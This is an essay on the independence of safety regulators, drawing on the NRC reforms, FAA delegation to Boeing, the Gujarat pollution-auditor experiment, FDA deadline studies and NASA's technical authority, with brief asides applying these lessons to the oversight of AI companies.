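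The damage had built up over years, so the 47 extra days did not cause it. The NRC's longer failure was that it did not know the plant's condition. GAO found that inspectors had seen signs of leaks and corrosion but had not recognised their importance or fully passed them on. In a second inquiry, Bell examined what the NRC had missed during a refuelling stop in April 2000. *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* (Bell, 2004) reports that the NRC's own managers acknowledged an "institutional failure" there. FirstEnergy had made matters worse by giving the NRC false information about its earlier inspections, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

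The NRC had its own budget and chain of command, and the legal power to close the Davis-Besse plant. But it still relied on the owner for much of its information, and its staff knew what a shutdown would cost.

### Executive Order 14300

On 23 May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered an overhaul of the NRC, based on the opposite complaint. *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), published in the Federal Register, argued that the agency had tried to protect Americans from the most remote risks without regard for the harm this did to the country. Between 1954 and 1978 the United States authorised 133 reactors that were later completed. Only two of those authorised since have entered commercial operation. Trump wanted to raise the country's nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050.

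Congress had already instructed the NRC, in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, to regulate in a way that does not "unnecessarily limit" the civilian use of nuclear energy. Trump's order went further by adding "facilitating nuclear power" to the agency's mission and directing it to weigh economic and national security benefits alongside safety. The NRC thus took on part of the duty to promote nuclear power that Congress had removed from its predecessor in 1974.

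Under the order, the NRC must set deadlines of at most 18 months for a final decision on a new reactor and one year for a decision on whether an existing reactor may keep operating. It can pause a deadline only if the applicant fails to do its part. The NRC charges applicants by the hour and depends on fees for most of its budget, so the order enforces the deadlines by capping the hours the agency can bill. If a review exceeds the cap, the NRC must cover the extra cost itself.

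This cap gives the NRC a stake in the schedule. Previously the NRC lost nothing when a review ran late, and because it billed by the hour, a slow review even brought in more money. The cap corrects for both, but nobody has calculated whether its size matches the harm that delay causes. Drug regulators have worked to similar deadlines for decades, and researchers have measured some of the effects.

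The order also asked the NRC to reconsider the assumption behind American radiation limits that any dose, however small, adds some risk of cancer in proportion to its size. Scientists cannot measure the effect reliably at very low doses, and the assumption may be too cautious. But the White House had already called it flawed in the order requesting the review.

The NRC was supposed to finish rewriting its rules by 23 November 2026, 18 months after the order, but it missed that date. *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (Murphy, 2026), a Reuters report from September, quoted NRC chairman Ho Nieh as expecting the work to continue "well into next year". The largest part, a 553-page proposal covering how companies site, license, build and run reactors, came out on 1 July. Nieh wanted the commissioners to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027,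 according to *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, an article in the trade magazine POWER.

Some smaller changes are already final. New rules for hearings, in which members of the public and others can contest a licence, apply to cases announced from 3 December 2026. The rules set strict completion dates to meet the order's deadlines, as lawyers explained in the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

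In November the NRC also issued a rule narrowing the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts that Congress made permanent in 1957. The committee would no longer automatically review applications to renew licences. It would also lose the right to recommend a new rule and receive an answer within 90 days. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December. The committee's chairman supports the rule. The committee could never veto a licence, so the NRC would lose only some outside advice.

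In February 2026 the NRC also announced that its licensing and inspection teams would work together in three units, for new reactors, operating reactors and nuclear materials. In POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026), the agency said this would create "a single point of accountability". Licensing staff may learn more from inspectors this way, and poor communication was one of the failures at Davis-Besse. But the head of each unit will answer both for issuing licences on time and for inspecting the plants that receive them.

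### Who can overrule or remove the commissioners

For decades, presidents reviewed the rules that ordinary departments wrote but exempted independent agencies such as the NRC. Trump ended the exemption in February 2025 with Executive Order 14215, and the NRC must now submit its significant rules to the White House. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, argued in September 2026 that his orders had compromised the agency's political independence. Nieh rejected this, telling Murphy that the NRC followed the administration's general policies, as other executive agencies do, but that "We make and we own our regulatory decisions".

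Nieh's answer is stronger for individual licences than for rules, because the White House review does not cover decisions on particular reactors. But a president who can change the rules has less need to interfere with individual licensing decisions.

When Trump signed the nuclear orders, the White House said the orders would not remove any of the NRC's five commissioners (NBC Los Angeles, *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*). Three weeks later, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democrat and former chairman whose term ran until 2029. Hanson said Trump gave no cause. Trump made Nieh chairman in January 2026, and by March the NRC had five members again, including two Democrats.

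On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court settled much of the legal question in *Trump v. Slaughter*. It ruled six to three that the president could remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause, and it overruled the 1935 precedent on which independent agencies had relied. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that officials who use the president's power must answer to the president, who answers to the voters. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor named the NRC among the agencies likely to lose their independence, according to *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026).

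The Court did not rule on the NRC, but the NRC's law protects its commissioners in the same words as the trade commission's. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes such protections as on "precarious legal footing". The justices treated issuing binding rules and deciding cases as executive power, and the NRC does both. On the same day, they made an exception for the Federal Reserve because of its distinct history. The NRC will probably not get an exception, and neither would a new commission with power to license AI models. In practice, the president can now dismiss NRC commissioners at will, although a dismissed commissioner could still challenge this in court.

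Congress could restore some protection by other means. The Congressional Research Service raised the option of requiring a supermajority for important votes. Since no more than three of the NRC's five members may belong to one party, a four-vote rule would require at least one vote from outside the president's party. It would also deter a president from dismissing the members outside that party, because the remaining three could not issue the licences the president wanted. But two members could then hold up even a sound licence.

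### Reactors the NRC does not license

A developer can also avoid the NRC, at least at first. The Department of Energy has long authorised the reactors at its own laboratories without an NRC licence. In Executive Order 14301, signed on the same day as the NRC overhaul, Trump directed the department to use that power for private companies' test reactors, and to have at least three reach criticality (a self-sustaining chain reaction) by 4 July 2026. Another order encouraged the military to build reactors for its bases, and the Army has started choosing sites.

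Four reactors met the deadline, according to POWER's *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* (2026). The last, built by Aalo Atomics in Idaho, went critical twenty minutes into 4 July, eight months after the company broke ground. Valar Atomics built its reactor in Utah, outside the national laboratories. POWER's *Valar Atomic’s Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical* (2026) reports that the department approved Valar's preliminary safety analysis in February and the final one on 23 April, and that the reactor went critical in June.

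These dates show that a motivated agency can approve small test reactors quickly, but they are weak evidence about safety. The companies demonstrated criticality at essentially zero power, which produces little heat and few of the radioactive products that make an accident dangerous. Valar later raised its reactor's power, which is a harder test.

The arrangement resembles the one Congress ended in 1974. The Department of Energy inherited the old Atomic Energy Commission's promotional work, and the president had set it a deadline for getting reactors running. It both owned the schedule and decided whether the reactors were safe to start. The Convention on Nuclear Safety probably does not forbid this, since it covers only civilian power plants on land and these were test reactors.

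A company that wants to sell electricity will normally still need an NRC licence. Trump's order requires the NRC to create a faster route for designs that the energy or defence department has tested. It calls for the NRC to look only at risks from the new use and not to revisit those the department has already addressed. Read literally, this would let a department that promotes reactors settle part of the safety case.

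The NRC's final rule, issued in October 2026, is narrower. It lets applicants reuse test data and analysis from the other departments, and guidance on doing so took effect on 23 November. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, the agency said that nothing in the rule allows it to skip an independent review. Opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, feared that some military data would be classified and that the departments accept different levels of risk. The rule's effect will depend largely on how far a reviewer with an 18-month deadline questions an analysis that another part of government has already approved.

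### The cost of refusing and the cost of hurrying

Supporters of the overhaul have a good argument that regulators count the risks of approving a reactor but not the risks of delaying one. If the NRC licenses a reactor that later melts down, investigators will ask who approved it, but nobody can name the people who fell ill because it delayed a safe reactor and a coal plant ran for longer. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in *The Lancet* in 2007 that European coal power caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, and gas about 3. On those figures, replacing a one-gigawatt reactor's annual output of about 8 terawatt-hours with coal would cause around 200 deaths, and with gas around 20. American coal plants have become cleaner since, so the coal figure is probably too high for the United States today.

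After Fukushima, Japan shut down all its reactors, and electricity prices rose as utilities burned more imported fuel. The economist Matthew Neidell and colleagues estimated in 2019 that people heated their homes less as a result, and that at least 1,280 more of them had died by 2014, deaths for which no one had to take formal responsibility.

The argument is weaker as an explanation of why America built so few reactors. The NRC licensed fourteen large new reactors between 2012 and 2018. Owners finished two, at Vogtle in Georgia, abandoned two during construction and have not built the other ten. Gas had become cheap and the projects very expensive. Vogtle's licence took about four years, so an 18-month deadline would have saved about two and a half years, but building the reactors took more than a decade. Regulation can also raise building costs, for instance when the NRC demands design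 changes during construction, so the licensing period understates its effect. Joe Dominguez, who runs the largest American operator of nuclear plants, complained that the industry was "answering silly questions, not the important ones".

Critics of the overhaul worry about what the NRC will do if time runs out while its questions remain open. The NRC must decide within 18 months, but in principle it can still refuse, as it did in January 2022 when it rejected an application from the reactor company Oklo because information was missing. The deadline mainly puts pressure on the applicant if unanswered questions lead to a refusal, but if staff feel they cannot refuse, the burden of proof moves to them, as it did at Davis-Besse.

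Nieh says the NRC will take longer when safety requires it, and it recently did. It had planned to finish reviewing a uranium enrichment plant in Tennessee by April 2027, but moved the date to June after raising questions about the building's structural design, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Pushes Orano Project Ike Review to June 2027* (2026). This was an easy case, since the applicant, Orano, had asked for more time and did not expect the later date to delay its plant.

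Staffing may be a bigger problem than the deadlines. The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more posts at the NRC in the 2027 budget year. Bradley Crowell, one of the two Democratic commissioners, told senators in May 2026 that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks". Recent reviews have run ahead of schedule, but he said this was partly because they had arrived almost one at a time (EIN Presswire, *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*). He expected that pace to be harder to sustain once several unfamiliar designs arrived together. Less experienced reviewers would also have to rely more on what applicants told them.

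Another concern is that the president's power to remove commissioners puts the NRC under the same superior as the department that promotes reactors. A president can weigh the benefits of electricity, which the law long required the NRC to ignore, and bears more of the blame for an accident than any commissioner. But serious accidents are too rare for the threat of blame to restrain someone who serves for four years. The United States has 94 commercial reactors. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of core damage, the level the NRC uses as a goal, the chance of at least one such accident in a presidential term is about 4%. If weaker oversight tripled the risk, the chance would be about 11%, so a president who allowed this would probably still leave office with more reactors and no such accident.

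## Checkers paid by those they check, and checkers working to deadlines

The NRC employs its own reviewers, although they depend on a plant's owner for much of their information. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, leaves much of the reviewing to employees of the manufacturers. These employees act for the government in this work, but the manufacturer decides their pay, assignments and promotions, and sets the deadline for finishing the aircraft.

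### How a manufacturer certifies its own aircraft

A manufacturer must show that a new design complies with the FAA's regulations, and the FAA must find that it does. Federal law lets the agency delegate these findings to qualified people outside it. For decades it appointed individual engineers, who worked for manufacturers or as independent consultants and dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created Organization Designation Authorization, a programme under which it authorises a company and the company appoints the engineers. Boeing received its authorisation in 2009. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing appointed and managed about 1,500 of these *authorised representatives*.

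The FAA has good reasons to delegate. A manufacturer's engineers know the product better than any government inspector could, and aviation authorities around the world rely on them. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told senators in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Even with the money, it would have to hire many of those people from the companies it regulates. Delegation was also in use from March 2009 to the end of 2018, when accidents on scheduled American airlines killed only one passenger. Better engines, training and air traffic control contributed to that record, so it doesn't prove that delegation is safe, but it does make it hard to argue that delegation is reckless.

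The FAA meant to hand over routine and well-understood items and keep new or safety-critical ones for its own staff. That plan depends on the agency knowing which items are critical, and it learns this mostly from the manufacturer.

### Pressure on Boeing's representatives

Boeing designed the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus model. The plane's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a pilot's command. MCAS acted on readings from a single sensor. On 29 October 2018 in Indonesia and 10 March 2019 in Ethiopia, false readings led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the crew lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

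In 2013 the FAA had delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. An international panel of regulators found that the FAA had first kept the safety documents on MCAS for its own staff and then delegated them too. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had two technical staff for each aircraft programme, and some of them were new engineers.

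The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure documented four matters that Boeing's representatives knew about but, as far as its staff could establish, never reported to the FAA. In 2013 a representative agreed to a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might bring more certification work and pilot training. Several representatives knew that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, and had found the result "catastrophic"; federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. In 2016 a representative asked whether crews could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly, and colleagues decided that this broke no requirement. The fourth matter was a warning light that did not work on most of the aircraft Boeing was delivering.

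Some evidence suggests that these people kept quiet because Boeing paid them, but the committee did not trace any of the four silences to a threat. In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its representatives, and 39% of the more than 520 who responded said they had experienced "undue pressure". Of all respondents, 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The survey asked about perceptions, however, and roughly two thirds of the representatives did not answer it. The programme's managers also kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and Boeing gave the chief project engineer restricted stock after the MAX's first flight to thank him for keeping to schedule.

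Boeing's communication rules are another possible explanation. Under the older system, an engineer with a doubt could call a contact at the FAA, whereas under the newer one, representatives communicated with the agency through Boeing's managers and advisers, partly to save FAA specialists from too many inquiries. No rule required representatives to pass on a concern about a design that complied with regulations, so a conscientious engineer could raise a problem, hear from colleagues that the design complied, and stop there. The older system had also given the FAA power over engineers' careers, which counteracted their employer's. One engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that in the old one "we'd lose our livelihood" for failing to decide as the FAA would.

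FAA managers felt the pressure too, so taking the work back into the agency would not have removed it. At least twice they overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, over the MAX's rudder cables and over lightning protection on the 787. In an FAA survey in 2019 and 2020, 56% of respondents in the certification service thought outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff invited responded, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to reply.

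A committee appointed by the transportation secretary, however, reported in January 2020 that the delegation system was well controlled and promoted safety. The committee and the House staff could both be right, because the committee assessed the whole system and the staff looked only at Boeing. A system that works for most manufacturers can still fail when the FAA is overseeing one as large as Boeing.

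### The 2020 reforms and the return of authority

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires the FAA to approve the engineers a manufacturer appoints and to give them advisers at the agency. Supervisors who interfere with the engineers' delegated work face civil penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and the FAA may not delegate findings on a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave. The Act also stops the FAA from rewarding its own employees for meeting certification deadlines, but it left the appointed engineers on the manufacturer's payroll.

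In 2021 Boeing moved the management of its representatives away from the engineers who design its aircraft, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson for the representatives. The Act also required an outside review, for which a panel of experts interviewed more than 250 people at Boeing and the FAA. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, published in February 2024, made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. It concluded that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not ended them, "particularly with regards to salary and furlough ranking". An engineer who makes an unwelcome finding may keep the job but get a smaller raise, or be placed higher on the list for layoffs. Such retaliation is hard to prove, because a manager can give another reason for a raise of 2% instead of 4%.

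Some engineers told the panel that they had new supervisors on paper but still reported to the old ones. A supervisor who set an engineer's pay could also take part in the annual audit of that engineer's work for the FAA. FAA interviewees described cases in which the agency's managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the FAA's oversight team and Boeing's own representatives, without consulting either. When the panel asked Boeing for data showing whether its reforms were working, the company supplied none.

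The panel also calculated that product safety accounted for about 4% of executives' annual bonus for 2022. That percentage doesn't measure how much attention executives gave to safety, since after a crash they can also lose their jobs and their shares can fall in value.

The panel and the House investigators differed on how much representatives should tell the FAA. The House staff wanted them to report much more, including worries outside any formal requirement. The panel found that FAA employees were already asking representatives about matters beyond their delegated duties, such as suppliers and quality control, and told the agency to stop. If a representative becomes a general informant, colleagues may tell them less. The FAA probably needs a separate channel for those worries, open to every employee, so that representatives do not have to report them all.

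In September 2024 the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) recorded that the agency agreed with all 53 recommendations. In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years from June, so Boeing's employees kept making findings on the company's designs.

The FAA was slower to return control over the final certificate that each finished aircraft needs before delivery. It had taken over issuing these certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From late September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of them again, with Boeing and the FAA taking alternate weeks. If FAA inspectors found noticeably more defects in their weeks than Boeing's representatives found in theirs, that would suggest that who employs the inspectors affects what they find, provided that Boeing could not choose which aircraft to present in which week.

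### An experiment with pollution auditors

The MAX investigations could not establish how the same people would have behaved if someone else had paid them. Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat tested this question with pollution auditors. Gujarat requires industrial plants that could pollute heavily to have a private auditor measure their emissions each year and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose its own auditor and negotiated the fee.

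Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the regulator and reported it in 2013 in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system and left the rest under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central fund, at a fixed fee that covered proper measurement |
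| Rechecking | None that auditors expected | Engineers repeated a random sample of the readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | A bonus in the second year |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. The false readings clustered just below the legal limit, which suggests that auditors chose numbers that would pass without looking too good. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Auditors who worked under both systems in the same period reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference came from the arrangement and not from better auditors.

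The plants also reduced their emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much plants differ from one another). The average reduction was modest, but most of it came from the worst polluters. In a related experiment in Gujarat, the same researchers roughly doubled the number of government inspections at some plants and found only slightly better compliance. More accurate checking seems to have had a larger effect than more frequent inspections.

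Duflo and colleagues changed assignment, pay and rechecking together, so the overall result cannot show how much each contributed. There is a reason to think that no single change would have been enough. Suppose an honest report would cost an auditor future business worth R, and proper measurement costs C more than inventing a number. If inspectors recheck a share r of reports and a false one costs the auditor F, a self-interested auditor reports falsely when

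R + C > rF

In this invented example, R is $1,000, C is $200 and F is $3,000, and inspectors recheck one report in five when rechecks are in use.

| Arrangement | Gain from a false report | Expected penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses, no rechecks | $1,200 | $0 | False report |
| Random assignment only | $200 | $0 | False report |
| Rechecks only | $1,200 | $600 | False report |
| Random assignment and rechecks | $200 | $600 | Honest report |

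Random assignment removes the auditor's reason to please the plant but leaves a reason to skip the work. Rechecks deal with both if they are frequent enough. With these figures, when a large client is at stake, rechecks alone would work only if inspectors repeated more than 40% of the readings.

Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015. Applying the full set of reforms to aircraft would be harder. A second engineer can check a chimney reading by repeating the measurement, but two competent engineers may disagree about how fast a startled pilot will react. The FAA also cannot assign Airbus engineers at random to Boeing. It could still recheck a random sample of delegated findings, and it could pay representatives from a fund that manufacturers contribute to, so that employers no longer decide each representative's raise. Whoever places outside assessors inside AI companies will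 face the same choices about assignment and pay.

### Drug approvals just before a deadline

Reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) work to deadlines, though they do not work for the companies whose drugs they judge and no company sets their salaries. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted targets for how quickly it would decide on applications. By 2008, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the FDA aimed to decide 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority ones within six. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

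Critics had warned that the fees would make the FDA too dependent on the industry. "Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems" (*New England Journal of Medicine*, March 2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, examined the effect of the deadlines instead. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), the study used the approval times of all new molecular entities (drugs with an active ingredient the FDA had not approved before) that the agency reviewed between 1950 and 2004. After the deadlines took effect, approvals bunched in the weeks just before them.

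The researchers then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at other times. MM+M, a trade magazine for medical marketing, reported that 14% of the 97 drugs approved in that window later had serious safety problems, against 3% of the 216 others. Drugs approved in that window were also more likely to leave the market for safety reasons and to receive a "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest. Manufacturers were more likely to discontinue some dosage forms of these drugs.

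FDA staff replied in the journal later that year, arguing that the study had misclassified some drugs and that the association did not hold up when they used the agency's own records. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected their data and maintained that last-minute approvals still had more safety problems.

The objection mattered because the original percentages represent only about fourteen drugs in one group and six or seven in the other. If five of the fourteen had belonged in the second group, the rates would have been about 10% and 5%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In 2012, Carpenter and different colleagues used a larger set of safety measures and again found more problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. That makes an error in the original data less likely to explain the whole pattern, though the two studies shared an author.

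Some drugs are harder to judge than others, which also complicates the comparison. Reviewers approve an obviously good drug early and take all the time they have over a doubtful one, so last-minute approvals might be riskier even if the deadline didn't affect anyone's judgment. One check is to look at drugs approved soon after their deadlines, which reviewers presumably found at least as difficult. If difficulty were the whole explanation, those drugs should have had at least as many safety problems as the last-minute approvals. The 216 drugs in the original comparison included both early and late approvals, so the headline figures cannot settle this.

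If the deadline does affect judgment, it could push reviewers towards approval without anyone threatening them or offering a reward. The FDA can also meet its target by refusing a drug, but a refusal needs reasons that will survive a challenge from the company, and a reviewer with an unresolved doubt may not have time to develop them. Reviewers may also have less time to discuss the drug with colleagues or outside advisers. The 2012 study found some support for this in the records of the FDA's advisory committees.

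The deadlines probably still did more good than harm. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access to new drugs had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from unsafe drugs at no more than 56,000 years, even if the faster reviews were blamed for every drug withdrawn in the period. But much of the gain may have come from the extra reviewers that the fees paid for, and an agency could hire those without a strict deadline. Psychiatric Times quoted Carpenter and his co-authors as recommending "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines", which they thought would keep reviews just as efficient without the added risk. The NRC is instead setting shorter deadlines for reactor licences, with fewer staff.

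Since 2012 the FDA has counted the review deadline for a new molecular entity from about two months after the company applies, which gives reviewers more time. It can also extend a deadline by three months if the company submits a major addition to its application, but not because a reviewer has doubts. A reviewer who needs another month has to refuse the drug, approve it, or miss the deadline, which the target allows for one in ten decisions.

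## How an independent authority loses its force

A safety authority can keep its veto, its budget and its separate chain of command and still lose influence over the years. NASA strengthened its safety organisation after the Challenger accident, but Leveson, Barrett and colleagues argued in *Modeling, Analyzing, and Engineering NASA's Safety Culture* (2005) that those protections had slowly weakened by the time NASA lost Columbia. That year the office of NASA's chief engineer asked their MIT laboratory to study how the agency's new Independent Technical Authority, a system of warrant holders and trusted agents, might fail. The researchers listed possible failures and then simulated how the authority's influence might change over several decades.

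### Four ways to fail

Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005), in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, started from the danger that NASA wanted the authority to control, which they defined as poor engineering and management decisions that lead to an accident. They identified four general ways in which the authority could fail:

- It could approve something unsafe.
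- It could refuse something safe, which would get in the way of NASA's missions.
- It could take so long to decide that the decision had little effect.
- It could make good decisions that changed little about how NASA designed, built or flew its spacecraft.

The O-ring launch constraint, which Marshall imposed and then waived for every flight, was a good decision that changed nothing.

Needless refusals and late decisions don't directly cause accidents, but Dulac and colleagues included them because both would reduce support for the authority inside NASA. An authority without support struggles to get its good decisions carried out. The remedies also conflict. Taking an extra month on every request would probably catch more unsafe ones but delay the safe ones, and reviewers who have to hurry will miss more unsafe requests.

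The team then applied the four failures to each responsibility in NASA's plan. The chief engineer, for example, had to maintain technical standards. NASA might never write a standard, write an inadequate one, weaken a good one under outside pressure, or fail to update one when conditions changed. The team identified 250 risks and thought most of them important. That was too many to monitor closely, so the researchers sorted them into immediate concerns, longer-term concerns and those that ordinary management could handle. They used the simulation to work out which ones mattered most.

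### Two outcomes from 200 runs

The simulation used *system dynamics*, which represents an organisation as quantities that affect one another over time. The model had nine linked parts, including the launch rate, the age of the shuttles, the skills of the safety staff and the authority itself. The researchers ran the model 200 times, randomly varying the settings that described the authority, such as its resources, by up to 30% above or below their baseline values. Each run covered 1,000 months, or about 83 years.

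In more than 75% of the runs, the authority's influence peaked quickly, declined slowly and then levelled off, and risk stayed low for a long period. In the others, its influence rose just as fast but then collapsed, and serious accidents became frequent. The early rise in influence therefore did not predict which path the authority would take.

Even the successful runs had an accident near the end. Dulac, Owens and colleagues (2007) explained in *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis for NASA's Constellation* that the modellers had inserted it. It therefore shows how the simulated organisation reacted to a shock, not when an accident would happen. Dulac and colleagues, however, attributed one such accident, around month 850, to ageing equipment.

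### Complacency and overload

The slow decline began with the authority's own success. When accidents became rare, managers began to see safety as a solved problem and moved money and people to more urgent work. The safety analyses then got worse, and the authority lost influence because it depended on them. An accident would usually take years to follow, so the cuts looked harmless, which encouraged managers to make more. The team had seen a similar cycle in a simpler model of the shuttle programme, and concluded that NASA should examine safety most carefully when a programme seems most successful.

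Overload caused the collapse in runs where the authority started with too little money, staff or power. As the number of reported problems rose, warrant holders and trusted agents at first coped by working faster, but beyond a certain point they cut corners. Hurried investigations produced weak fixes, which led to more problems and more work. The authority lost credibility, and accidents began. Managers then gave safety more money, but by this stage few people listened to the authority. Its overwhelmed staff issued many waivers so that NASA could keep flying.

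A small invented example shows why such a collapse is hard to reverse. Suppose an authority receives n new problems a month, and a fraction f of its investigations fail, so that those problems come back. In the long run the number it has to investigate each month is

T = n / (1 − f)

Suppose also that its staff can properly investigate 12 problems a month, or 15 if they rush. One in ten problems comes back after a proper investigation, and three in ten after a rushed one.

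| New problems a month | Share that come back | Total to investigate | Can the staff cope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 11.1 | Yes, and properly |
| 12 | 10% | 13.3 | Only by rushing |
| 12 | 30% | 17.1 | No, the backlog grows |
| 10 | 30% | 14.3 | Only by rushing |

When the number of new problems rises from ten to twelve a month, the authority starts rushing, which creates more work than it saves. The staff still have to rush when the number falls back to ten, which they managed comfortably before. They would need temporary help to return to careful work, and would need it most when their reputation was at its lowest.

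Dulac and colleagues thought the bottleneck was a reason to spread technical decisions among more people. To counter complacency, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) suggested in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that someone outside the organisation enforce its safety standards, so that managers could not cut safety work whenever budgets or schedules tightened. The NRC's handling of Davis-Besse suggests that schedule pressure can affect outsiders too, but an organisation's managers would at least find it harder to cut their funding.

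### Warning signs

A growing number of waivers is an obvious sign that an authority is weakening, but in the simulation waivers accumulated quickly only once risk was already rising. If the same is true of real organisations, a cap on open waivers may take effect too late to prevent the decline, though it could still limit the damage.

The number of problems under investigation rose at the same time as risk, so it gave an earlier warning. But a low number can also mean that nobody is reporting problems to the authority, as when NASA stopped requiring projects to report safety trends in 1983. The researchers suggested checking the number against NASA's separate database of reported problems.

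They thought the best early sign might be the authority's own health, because its influence and credibility closely tracked the point at which risk began to rise sharply. Nobody can measure credibility directly, but engineers know which jobs their colleagues respect, and an authority that can keep recruiting the best engineers probably still has influence. NASA could have tracked the quality of its warrant holders and trusted agents, how many left, and how many people applied to replace them. These measures also depend on pay and the wider job market, so it would make sense to compare them with recruitment for project jobs. By this standard, the NRC's recent loss of its most experienced staff is a bad sign, whatever its legal powers.

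The researchers also found a weakness that no trend would reveal. Warrant holders had their own budgets and managers to protect them from project pressure, but trusted agents, who could also have project jobs, did not. A heavy workload could make agents less alert to safety problems. Although the person who held the veto was independent, much of the information behind the decision was not, because many of the safety analyses came from NASA and contractor employees outside the authority.

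### How far to trust the model

The 75% figure describes the simulations and does not estimate the chance that a real authority will succeed. The authority was too new to have a record, so the researchers built the model from NASA's plans, accident reports and their own experience of the agency, and used their judgment to set the baseline values. A real authority with half the baseline funding would fall outside everything they simulated. Random variation between runs adds only about six percentage points of uncertainty either way, so running the model thousands of times would have made the figure little more reliable.

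The modellers also assumed that success would lead to complacency and that overload would lower the quality of investigations. The simulation can show what follows from those assumptions, but it can't confirm them. Both are plausible, and the shuttle's history fits the first one well, though the researchers had used that history to build the model.

NASA helped pay for the research, partly through the authority's own programme in the chief engineer's office. The results included a way for the sponsor's new programme to collapse, so they do not look like an attempt to please the sponsor. But the team had an interest in showing that its method worked, and NASA replaced the warrant system before anyone could compare the predictions with events.

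The 2007 study modelled NASA's programme to replace the shuttle, drawing on interviews with 44 NASA employees. In the model, enforcing the schedule very aggressively shortened development by less than 2% but made the finished spacecraft much less safe. Putting highly respected engineers in charge of safety work made the spacecraft much safer at little cost. These results also depend on the modellers' assumptions, but if the schedule result is even roughly right, a manager who overrules a safety authority to save time may save very little.

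### England's Building Safety Regulator

England has a recent example of an authority with a strong veto that decides too late. In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, killed 72 people. The fire exposed weak enforcement, misleading marketing of building products and conflicts of interest in building inspections, according to Designing Buildings' *The Building Safety Regulator*. Developers had been able to choose and pay the private inspectors who checked their work. Parliament created the Building Safety Regulator in 2022, and in October 2023 it became the only body that could give building control approval for *higher-risk buildings*. These are buildings at least 18 metres or seven storeys high that contain two or more homes or are hospitals or care homes.

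In England, a higher-risk building project has to pass three checks, called gateways. Gateway 1 covers fire safety at the planning stage. Gateway 2 is a "hold point" before construction, as Legal 500's *Higher Risk Buildings And Gateway 3* (2026) explains, and a builder who starts without approval breaks the law. At gateway 3 the regulator checks the completed work. Because the builder has to wait for approval, a slow decision holds up the project but keeps its full effect. A slow decision can lose its effect at NASA, where a project manager may proceed at risk while a dispute continues.

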